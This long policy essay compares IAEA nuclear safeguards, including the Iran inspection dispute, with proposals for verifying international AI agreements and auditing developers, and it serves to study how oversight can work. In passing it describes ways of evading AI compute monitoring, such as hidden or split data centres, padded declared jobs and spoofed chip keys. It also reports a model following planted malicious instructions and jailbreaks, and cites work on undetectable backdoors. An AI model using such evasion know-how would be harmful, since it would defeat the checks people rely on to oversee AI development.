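The analysts then prioritize each objective based on the state's technical abilities, how close the material is to weapons use, how well inspectors could detect the step and how many paths include it. For example, if several paths end in the same kind of reprocessing plant, looking for that plant covers all of them. An annual plan specifies how often and how intensively inspectors will use each tool.

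The inspectors need to detect only one step, because the state has to complete all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that they have a 50 percent chance of detecting each of the two steps at declared sites and a 20 percent chance of detecting each of the two hidden steps. If these chances are independent, the state has a 16 percent chance of completing all four steps undetected, so the inspectors have an 84 percent chance of detecting at least one. If the state shuts them out of the declared sites, their chance falls to 36 percent.

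In 2024 the IAEA finished revising this method to make its results more consistent. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define a model secret facility, with standard times for processing a significant quantity. Analysts use this model to estimate how long each path would take. A path of two years or less is "near term", one of two to five years is "medium term" and anything longer is "long term". Short paths and those that use the most sensitive material get higher detection goals, and each step gets a target that contributes to the goal for the whole path.

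### How a state earns lighter inspection

The best result a state can get in the IAEA's yearly assessment is the *broader conclusion*, that all of its nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. The agency can draw this conclusion only if it finds no sign that the state diverted declared material or had undeclared material or activities. The state therefore needs both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The IAEA first drew the broader conclusion in 1999.

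Once the IAEA has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, the state can move to *integrated safeguards*, under which the IAEA reduces some routine inspections. For example, it can wait longer than three months between checks of spent fuel. The plutonium in that fuel can't be used in a weapon until someone extracts it, so a longer wait is less dangerous when the IAEA is confident that the state has no hidden reprocessing plant. The first plan tailored to a state under integrated safeguards took effect in Australia in 2001. By 2014 the IAEA had such plans for 53 states, and the Japan Atomic Energy Agency counts 71 states under integrated safeguards in 2024.

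Inspectors make up for some of the lost visits by making others harder to predict. By 2014 they could arrive unannounced at 50 facilities in 23 states. Some operators also submit records to an electronic "mailbox", which time-stamps them and prevents their withdrawal. Inspectors later check a random selection. Both methods make checks less predictable, as game theorists who study inspections recommend.

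A bad past doesn't permanently rule out lighter treatment. Libya admitted in 2003 that it had pursued nuclear weapons in secret, yet by 2014 it was among the 53 states with tailored plans. Lighter treatment depends on evidence that the IAEA has to renew every year, so a state can also lose the broader conclusion without doing anything wrong. The European Union noted in June 2026 that the IAEA had again been unable to draw it for Ukraine, because conditions outside Ukraine's control, caused by the invasion, had stopped inspectors from verifying some declared material.

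Tailored plans have not shifted many inspections from trusted states to suspect ones. By June 2025 the IAEA had applied its revised method to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. Almost all could expect the same number of field checks or fewer, and a few could expect slightly more. The agency was still adapting the method for states without the broader conclusion, and had not yet assessed whether to use it for the nuclear-weapon states.

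### Russia's objection

The IAEA calls its broader approach the *state-level concept*. Besides path analysis, it takes account of six "state-specific factors":

1. the state's agreement and the latest conclusion about it;
2. its nuclear industry and related technical abilities;
3. the quality of its own system for tracking nuclear material;
4. the IAEA's ability to use particular measures there;
5. the nature and extent of the state's cooperation;
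6. the IAEA's experience of working there.

Several governments worried about how the agency would use these factors, and Russia objected at an IAEA symposium in October 2014. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, praised the older system because the amount of material and the type of plant determined the inspections in advance, and states with the same legal obligations got the same treatment, whatever their politics. He argued that a system that varied by state could be used to punish some governments and reward others for their loyalty.

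Berdennikov also thought the last two factors were subjective, since they rested on the opinions of IAEA staff. He thought the second was vague enough to cover almost any ability. The IAEA could also use information from other governments and private individuals. Berdennikov warned that interested parties might make false allegations to put pressure on a state, and that intelligence services might use the agency to check their own information. Russia wanted the agency to disclose the source of any outside information it used and defend it openly before the Board.

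The IAEA had answered part of this criticism two months earlier. It said that path analysis examines what a state could technically do and does not judge whether the state intends to do it. It described all six factors as objective, promised to use the same procedures for every state with the same type of agreement, and said that tailored plans would give it no new legal powers. It also expected nearly all of its information to keep coming from the states and its own inspections.

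That is a good answer to the charge that the IAEA guesses at motives, and the standard model facility has since reduced the analysts' discretion. Russia was one of the 13 countries that provided experts for that work. The answer is weaker on cooperation, because an inspector can record that a state refused three visits and filed two reports late, but must still judge how much those failures matter before calling its cooperation poor. To avoid Russia's complaint, an overseer could publish in advance the consequences of each kind of refusal.

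Iraq's history supports both sides of the debate over outside information. In 1991 a defector and intelligence from other governments helped inspectors find Iraq's enrichment equipment, and such sources might have stayed silent if the IAEA had to name them. In March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion, the agency announced that documents another government had supplied about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. Outside tips are therefore useful, but inspectors need the time and independence to test them.

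Russia's preferred system would also have kept the weakness that Iraq exploited. Rules based only on declared material and plants are fair and predictable, but under them inspectors would pay no more attention to a state with a good hiding place than to one without. Russia had little at stake as an inspected state, since its agreement opens hardly any of its facilities to inspection.

### When Iran closed the door

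Iran has a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol in force. It applied one provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). In May 2025 the IAEA reported that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It saw no credible sign that such a programme was continuing, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* notes. On June 12 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations.

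Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. On the first day of the attacks, Iran told the IAEA that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The agency replied that Iran had to declare any material it moved out of a safeguarded facility (IAEA, 2025).

Kelly (2026) reported in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* that the IAEA estimates Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. If all of it was at 60 percent, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The timeliness goal for such material is one month. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* that when the Board met on November 19, 2026, inspectors had been unable to verify the stock for about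 17 months, and Iran had not said what had happened to it.

Iran has allowed some inspections, but in the quarter before that meeting inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. A power reactor is a much less direct route to a weapon than a stock of highly enriched uranium, so counting inspections alone would make Iran look more open than it is. Iran also refused to show inspectors another enrichment plant or its design plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

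Two agreements failed to restore access to the bombed sites. Iran and the IAEA signed the first in Cairo in September 2025. The second was an interim accord between Iran and the United States in June 2026, which the two countries soon interpreted differently. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the accord required inspections, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them.

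Iran says it can't safely let inspectors into places that have been attacked. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable" and would conflict with its essential security. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that no technical obstacle remains. A government that fears more air strikes has a reason to hide its uranium whether or not it plans to build a bomb, so Iran's refusal is weaker evidence of a weapons plan than it would be in peacetime. The refusal deprives inspectors of the same information whatever Iran's motive.

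The IAEA has not announced that Iran diverted the uranium, and for 2025 it drew no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several facilities. The Board treated Iran's refusal to provide the access and reports it owed as a breach in itself, and made a further finding of non-compliance in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). It didn't have to prove what Iran had done with the uranium.

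On September 9, 2026, the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The IAEA has no stronger formal step, and it can't impose sanctions that all states must follow. After a similar report in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it didn't comply. This time Russia and China voted against the referral, and the Arms Control Association thinks the Council is unlikely to act because either could veto a resolution. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said later that month that Iran would accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

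## What can be verified about a state-backed developer?

No government has accepted inspection of its AI work comparable to the inspection Iran agreed to for its nuclear sites. When Iran shut inspectors out, the IAEA could at least cite that agreement. An overseer worried about a state-backed developer therefore has to start with the government behind it and what that government has agreed to.

If a foreign government agreed to inspection, inspectors could gather evidence inside data centres, using whatever powers the agreement gave them, as they do under nuclear safeguards agreements. Without such an agreement, outsiders have no right of access and have to rely on intelligence, satellite images, records of chip sales and any models the developer publishes. The overseer's own government might also run secret AI projects. Its laws apply to those projects in principle, but officials can classify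 the evidence so that only a few legislators see it.

Most of the research concerns governments that have accepted inspection but may still cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail what inspectors could check and how.

### Declared work and hidden work

An agreement might require, for example, that developers test every new frontier model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, each country first declares its large clusters of AI chips and what it used them for. Inspectors then try to confirm four things:

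- the declared jobs happened as the country described them;
- the declared models, data and code obey the rule;
- the known data centres did no other large jobs;
- the country has no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

If all four are true, the country can't have broken the rule on a large scale. But a government that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one of the checks. Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors would catch a false description 90 percent of the time, a forbidden model 95 percent, an unlisted job at a known site 80 percent and a hidden data centre 20 percent. The government would build the hidden data centre and face a 20 percent chance of being caught. Raising the other three figures to 99 percent wouldn't change that chance.

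Nuclear inspectors have an advantage because a state must complete every step toward a weapon, while they need to detect only one. AI inspectors can improve their odds by adding detection methods where they are weakest. Three independent methods that each have a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre would together have a 49 percent chance of finding it.

The rule about the weakest check is approximate. A government might choose a riskier method of cheating if the safest one costs too much. It might also spread a violation across known and hidden sites so each part is too small to notice.

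### Why small-scale computing escapes

Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. If 5,000 chips average 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they can do about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is above the European Union's threshold for presuming systemic risk. A month-long run on 1,000 chips would involve only about 10^24 operations and fall outside the scheme.

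Baker and colleagues chose this limit partly to avoid intrusive checks on ordinary computing. Inspectors would also rely on samples and estimates, so they might not be able to tell a small violation from a measurement error. Missing small violations matters most once a dangerous model exists, because running a few copies takes far fewer chips than training it. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even if nobody runs it at scale.

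The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, proposes a much lower limit. Its draft treaty, in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power in one place than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the rate assumed above, 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. These limits would make secret training much harder, but inspectors would have to check many organizations besides the leading AI companies.

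### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the inspectors' methods into six "layers". Each could in principle cover all four checks by itself, so one layer could make up for another's failure.

| Layer | What it could show | Readiness | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code and data produced a model | Some features exist, but their security is doubtful | Whether the owner or manufacturer tampered with the chips |
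| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared job | Needs research and new hardware | Encrypted traffic, and traffic the taps can't reach |
| Analog sensors | Whether power use fits the declared job | Needs research and a trusted cluster for analysis | Jobs small enough to fit in the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation an employee knows about | Could start soon | Violations by a small, loyal team |
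| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Could start soon | Consistent lies |
| National intelligence | Any violation, even without the state's consent | Already exists | What the agencies missed, and whether other countries believe them |

Chip features would give the clearest view. *Secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could log each job and digitally sign the result to confirm which code and data produced it. Some designs also make the chip block forbidden work.

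Inspectors would be trusting the security features of a chip that the inspected country owns and may have made. Such features have a poor record even against opponents weaker than a state. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and its rival AMD's security technologies. A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

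Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides can examine a simple device more easily than an advanced chip. A network tap records a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors compare the sample with what the declared job should have produced. Recording all the traffic would require engineers to redesign hardware next to the chips or inside the same package.

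Analog sensors measure things like power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals. Inspectors also rerun random parts of the declared job on chips they trust. If the job ran more slowly than it should have, or the chips drew more power than it needed, the chips may also have been doing undeclared work. A government could try to hide that work by declaring a deliberately wasteful program, so inspectors have to estimate how fast an efficient version would run.

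These measurements are imprecise. In a country with a million monitored chips, a 3 percent margin of error could hide the work of 30,000 chips, several times the number Baker and colleagues count as large-scale. Narrowing the margin might require a device for every chip, which means making and installing millions of them.

The other three layers depend on how hard it is for many people to keep a secret. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3 and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 287 people who knew about a violation had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent. With a hand-picked team of 20, it would be 18 percent. A government can also watch or threaten the people it picks, so each person's chance of reporting may be lower than 1 percent.

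For this reason, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly meet employees in person. Employees can then report something without requesting a meeting, which would attract attention. But automation may leave fewer people who know anything. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that AI already does a large share of the research there, though people still build data centres and decide what to train.

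Interviews can expose even people who don't mean to reveal anything, if their accounts conflict. Intelligence agencies can search without permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But smaller countries would have to trust the larger ones that have such agencies, and the agencies may refuse to share evidence that could expose a source.

These human sources also make technical cheating riskier. A government needs people to design a hidden flaw in a chip and get it past the factory's checks, and any of those people might reveal it.

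### Looking for hidden data centres

Hidden data centres are likely to be the weakest point, because inspectors have to search a whole country instead of a known site. Satellites can spot a large new building with unusual cooling equipment, but they may miss a data centre that is underground, underwater or inside an ordinary factory. Developers can also spread a training run over several smaller sites. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, a site with 5,000 H100s needs about 7 megawatts, which would be easy to conceal in an industrial area.

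*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for the buildings that house them. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centres, install cameras to check that none are removed, and record new chips as they leave the factory. Baker and colleagues also propose random checks on the location of individual chips until the chips are destroyed.

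Access to AI chips could give states a reason to accept inspection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making these chips, while each kind of sensitive equipment that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of frontier AI.

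That reward means less to a country that can make its own chips. Inspectors would also need that country's permission to monitor the factories on its territory. Chips sold before tracking began are also hard to account for, because their owners may have moved or resold them.

A chip's response time could also help to verify its location. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that uses such delays to estimate which country a chip is in. This may catch smugglers, but a government might extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to answer from somewhere else.

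### What "treaty-grade" assurance would take

AAL-4, the highest assurance level, is meant to work even against a well-resourced developer that cheats whenever it can. Brundage and colleagues describe the result as "treaty-grade" confirmation of a company's risks. An AAL-4 audit could confirm that a company had kept to an agreed limit on training models for dangerous tasks, even if the company had tried to evade it.

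Much of the evidence would come from hardware and software that auditors had checked for tampering. Logs across the company's systems would show whether anyone had altered them, and auditors could inspect the training data, weights and settings of every deployed model. Several independently chosen teams would work without shared tools or suppliers, so that a single compromised tool couldn't mislead them all. The teams would visit sites at short notice, and specialists would try to defeat the verification system.

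Auditors would also take some chips apart to look for alterations, which destroys them. If one chip in 1,000 had been altered, auditors would need to destroy about 3,000 chips chosen at random for a 95 percent chance of including an altered one, and they would still have to recognise the alteration. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $90 million, although they would make up only 0.3 percent of a million-chip fleet.

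Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-4 could miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography. They expect governments would have to take part, because auditors would need secret information and someone to enforce the findings. The auditors might need security clearances and might have to come from several countries.

A more basic limit is that AAL-4 applies to a company. A government could let auditors examine everything at its best-known laboratory while training a forbidden model at a defence ministry. The auditors' report on the laboratory would be correct, but other countries would learn little from it about the government. A treaty would therefore also need the nationwide search for chips that Baker and colleagues describe.

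### How soon could inspections work?

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that countries could probably verify many AI agreements, even if they had to do so very soon. Harack, Trager and colleagues seem less hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They judge that countries can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that a few years of intense work would probably make this possible.

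The two groups differ mainly about access. Scher and Thiergart agree that most of the technical methods need years of research, but they assume governments badly want an agreement and will let inspectors into data centres, so physical inspection can often replace the missing technology. Harack and colleagues assume armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work without exposing it. They also assume developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. On both views, inspectors could count chips in a willing country's commercial data centres now, but could not yet check its secret computing in a way the country would accept.

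Estimates for the hardware vary too. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one such device, a secure processor that attaches to an existing chip. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. Engineers have also had little money. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for one family of devices in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025.

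Tests so far have been small. The secure system that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tried handled only small models, and Nvidia's location software does not show what a chip is computing. Researchers who met in May 2026 to discuss trustworthy evidence about AI were still working on the basic methods.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner than the hardware but are less certain to work. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, and Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could depend on them alone. An early treaty would still have to rely heavily on them, along with inspections and intelligence.

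### Espionage, sovereignty and concentrated power

Governments have good reasons to hesitate even if the methods work. An inspector who can confirm what a model does may also learn how to copy it, and a sensor in a data centre could contain a hidden transmitter.

Harack and colleagues propose a way to test a secret model without handing it over. The developer's equipment first produces a *cryptographic commitment*, a short string of characters that fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The developer later sends the encrypted file to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard. Computers there confirm that the file matches the commitment, run the inspectors' tests and release only the result. Neither side sees the other's secrets, as long as nobody has tampered with the data centre.

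Some tests need judgment, which means letting a person see intermediate results. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do this work, because operators could erase an agent's memory afterwards. Both countries would then have to trust the agent. For sensors and taps, Baker and colleagues recommend simple, open designs that both sides have examined, no internet connection, and random checks in which the inspected country takes devices apart.

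Sovereignty is a harder problem when the hardware can enforce the rules, because a chip that refuses forbidden work could let a foreign government shut down another country's AI industry. China has already objected to something milder. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting inspectors see, but not block, each permission a chip receives.

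A government can also end an inspection. Baker and colleagues propose that a treaty treat refusal as a breach in itself, as the IAEA's Board did with Iran. If the evidence is ambiguous, inspectors could ask for an explanation, then investigate further, and only later demand that the country pause some of its chips. The country could blame a private firm for a violation, so the treaty could require governments to report violations on their territory. A government that should have noticed a violation but didn't report it would then come under suspicion itself.

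Verification could also give too much power to whoever runs it. An agency with records of every large AI computing job in a country would know a great deal about that country's companies and researchers. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict some AI research and put a council led by the United States and China in charge. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they consider the current race more dangerous. They also accept that the treaty would give up America's technological lead. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend them because governments could abuse them.

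Limiting inspection to large clusters of chips protects people from some of this surveillance, but it also lets small violations go undetected. Detecting them would require an agreement that allows more intrusive inspection.

### What the United States and China had agreed by late 2026

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for such a treaty, talked about AI several times in the autumn of 2026. On September 20 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The United States kept its chip export controls out of the discussion, so it did not offer the incentive that Belfield recommends.

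Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington but reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). They did agree to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

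On November 10, Bessent said the countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

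The most specific promise concerned weapons. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the promise would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

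None of these announcements included inspections or any other way to check compliance. An incident channel carries only what each government chooses to report, so it helps more with responding to accidents than with detecting concealment. Sharing test methods could be more useful later, because inspectors can't decide whether a model passes until both sides accept the test.

The military promise would be especially hard to verify. Harack and colleagues think that countries can barely verify rules on AI-enabled weapons today and that five years of serious effort would bring only limited improvement. A weapon moves around, its software can change after an inspection, and armies are reluctant to show rivals how it works.

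US and Chinese researchers are at least studying verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published five days after the Shenzhen summit, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) draw on past cooperation between the two countries to examine what each could verify about the other's AI.

### What a published model reveals

Without an agreement, the best evidence about a foreign developer may be a model it has released. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can examine the model's internals, retrain it to bring out hidden abilities or test it with its safeguards removed. The developer can't interrupt the tests or recognise the testers by their accounts. Auditors have to negotiate for this white-box access at other companies.

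In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek is a private company, and using it as an example doesn't imply that the Chinese government directs it. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

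CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI, so readers have reason to be cautious about its comparison. But other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the tests, which they can't do with a confidential audit.

These results show a good deal about the model but very little about DeepSeek. Weak safeguards might mean the company never tested them, or that it tested them and released the model anyway. The weights also can't show whether the company has a stronger unreleased model.

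Even the amount of computing behind a published model partly depends on trust. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the numbers in the model that it uses for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Anyone with the weights can confirm the number of parameters, but the number of tokens comes from DeepSeek. If the company had trained on three times as much text, the file would be the same size. The formula also leaves out failed runs and earlier experiments, which may have used many more chips.

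Testers also can't rule out that a published model has a backdoor, which a secret trigger would activate. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains certain simple kinds of model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even with full access to the weights. Nobody has shown that this works for a large language model.

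A government that wants to hide its strongest model can publish a weaker one, or nothing. An overseer should therefore use open weights to judge the risks of the released model, and look to chip sales, intelligence and former employees for evidence about the rest of the developer's work.

### Secret AI work by the overseer's own government

A domestic regulator may find it just as hard to examine its own government. New York's AI law, for example, appears to exclude government laboratories. The United States instead relies mostly on Congress and on *inspectors general*, who investigate the agencies they belong to.

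American law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of Congress "fully and currently informed" about intelligence activities. The committees can demand documents and influence budgets, which matters for AI because large data centres are expensive. But the president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders, and the defence secretary can restrict reports on some secret military programmes to the senior members of the relevant committees. Such a small group may include nobody who can judge whether a safety test was any good.

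Employees of intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees. Inspectors general can usually see more than outside auditors, but their jobs are less secure. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the one at the Defense Department.

Contractors are another source of evidence. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A company's auditor could confirm which model the company supplied, but would need a security clearance to see how a military unit had modified or used it. If the government trained its own model, the chip supplier's sales records might be the only evidence the government didn't control.

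The Senate's investigation of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme shows how much verification depends on who controls the records. The CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations in 2005. From 2009 Senate staff reviewed more than six million pages of documents, but they had to work in a building the CIA had leased, on a computer network it had supplied. In 2010 the agency removed hundreds of documents it had already given them. In 2014 its inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed the part of the network reserved for Senate staff, and the agency's director apologised.

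The committee had security clearances, a legal mandate and years to work, yet most of its report of more than 6,000 pages remains classified. Overseers of a secret AI project would need similar powers, as well as computers and log copies that the agency running the project couldn't alter.

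## Who decides which class a developer belongs to?

An overseer has to choose its checks before it has much evidence about the developer. Looking for skipped tests requires different people, powers and money from looking for a hidden data centre, so somebody has to decide, at least provisionally, whether to plan for carelessness, evasion or a government's help with concealment. A wrong decision either wastes scarce auditors on an honest firm or gives a dishonest one an audit it can easily defeat.

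### Four ways to assign a class

The simplest method is to classify developers by legal status, based on who owns them, where they are located and whether they work for a government. Anyone can check these facts, and developers can predict how they will be classified. Legal status also determines what the overseer may do, since a subpoena that works on a company in California can't force a foreign ministry to hand over records. But it is a poor guide to conduct. Wirecard was a private company, yet Germany's financial regulator ended up protecting it, and a state-owned laboratory may be hiding nothing.

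A developer's record is better evidence of how it behaves. According to Mitch and colleagues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires licensees to report performance indicators and security events, then focuses inspections on those with repeated or serious problems. In their illustrative scheme for AI, repeated incidents at a laboratory would likewise lead to more frequent inspections.

A developer's record contains only what it disclosed or somebody else found. Anthropic told the public about its missing biology filters, and a rival that kept quiet about the same gap would have a cleaner record. An overseer can reduce this effect by counting refusals, false statements and missed repair deadlines instead of faults that the developer reports itself. This doesn't help to classify new developers, which have no record.

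The overseer could also classify developers by their incentives and resources, much as nuclear analysts work out which routes to a weapon a state could take. A developer with spare chips, a close rival and a launch next month has more means and more reason to hide a bad test result than one with none of these. Outsiders can see most of this before anything goes wrong. But nearly every frontier developer has money, chips and rivals, so this method would put most of them in the same class. It is more useful for deciding what to inspect within a company, such as training runs large enough to be worth hiding.

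The last option is to stop sorting developers and design every check for the worst plausible one. Financial auditors come close to this when they presume that any client's managers might override its controls. With this approach, nobody has to accuse a developer of bad intent, and a developer can't get lighter checks by looking honest.

The main argument against holding every developer to the checks meant for the worst case is cost. American health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, and Mitch and colleagues report that the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while complaints rose. They also found that security rules deter some small firms from defence work. Both problems should be milder in AI, because frontier developers are few and mostly rich. But the worst plausible developer is state-backed, and the checks for that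 case don't exist yet, so no developer could pass if an overseer demanded them from everyone.

None of these methods justifies letting a developer of dangerous models certify itself. American health officials at first relied mostly on organisations to assess how well they protected patients' data. When the officials began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. Audits in 2019 found that some had no multifactor authentication, and the department now requires outside assessments for many contracts. Many of these organisations were probably careless rather than dishonest, but their self-assessments were still unreliable.

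### Why a screen for evasive firms would often be wrong

Suppose a regulator oversees 100 firms, of which 10 are evasive. Its screening method catches 80 percent of evasive firms and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. The method flags 17 firms, of which 8 are evasive and 9 are not. The 83 firms it clears include the other 2 evasive ones.

This is a good way to decide where to send auditors, because auditing the 17 flagged firms would reach 8 of the 10 evasive ones, while auditing 17 firms at random would reach only 1 or 2. It would be a bad basis for penalties or public accusations, because more than half of the flags are wrong.

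Screening works even less well in a field of about ten frontier developers. If one of the ten is evasive, the same method has a 20 percent chance of missing it and a 61 percent chance of flagging at least one of the other nine. The regulator also couldn't find out how accurate the method was from so few cases. Even if the method flagged none of nine honest developers, its false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 28 percent, and if it caught the only evasive one, that might be luck.

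The regulator wouldn't know how many evasive developers to expect. If three in ten were evasive, about 77 percent of the flags would be right on average, but if none were, every flag would be wrong. Ten well-funded developers could also study the screening method and change whatever it measured.

Screening is less necessary with so few developers, because a regulator that can examine all ten closely doesn't have to guess which ones need it. Mitch and colleagues note that regulators in other industries oversee thousands of organisations, whereas an AI regulator could deal with each developer directly and tailor its oversight.

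### Starting with cooperation

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to regulate firms without classifying them in advance. The regulator first seeks a firm's cooperation, then chooses its next step based on how the firm responds.

*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) describes the regulator's possible measures as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the top, loss of the licence. The regulator moves up the pyramid when a firm fails to reform and back down when it reforms.

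In *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, Braithwaite (2005) explains why the measures come in this order. Dialogue costs the regulator little and works on managers who want to obey the law. When it fails, it is most often because the managers have calculated that breaking the law is profitable, so the regulator raises the penalties until it isn't. If penalties also fail, the managers may not know how to comply, and the regulator has to remove them or close the business.

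The sanctions at the top of the pyramid therefore often apply to incompetent firms. A careless AI developer that repeatedly promised and failed to repair its filters could lose permission to train large models, even without proof of bad intent.

Starting with punishment would waste money on firms that were willing to comply, and might make their managers less willing. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule and 5 percent would try to evade it. He thought the other 75 percent would obey as long as the evaders faced a credible threat of punishment.

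A regulator that always starts with trust will fail to stop the first violation by a firm that always cheats. That is tolerable if the violation is an unpaid tax bill, but it may be far too harmful if the violation releases the weights of a dangerous model, because nobody can recall them. Baldwin and Black list among the main criticisms of the pyramid that a regulator controlling catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the upper levels. Braithwaite would still presume in favour of dialogue, even with a nuclear operator whose violations put thousands of lives at risk, but accepts that there can be compelling reasons to skip it.

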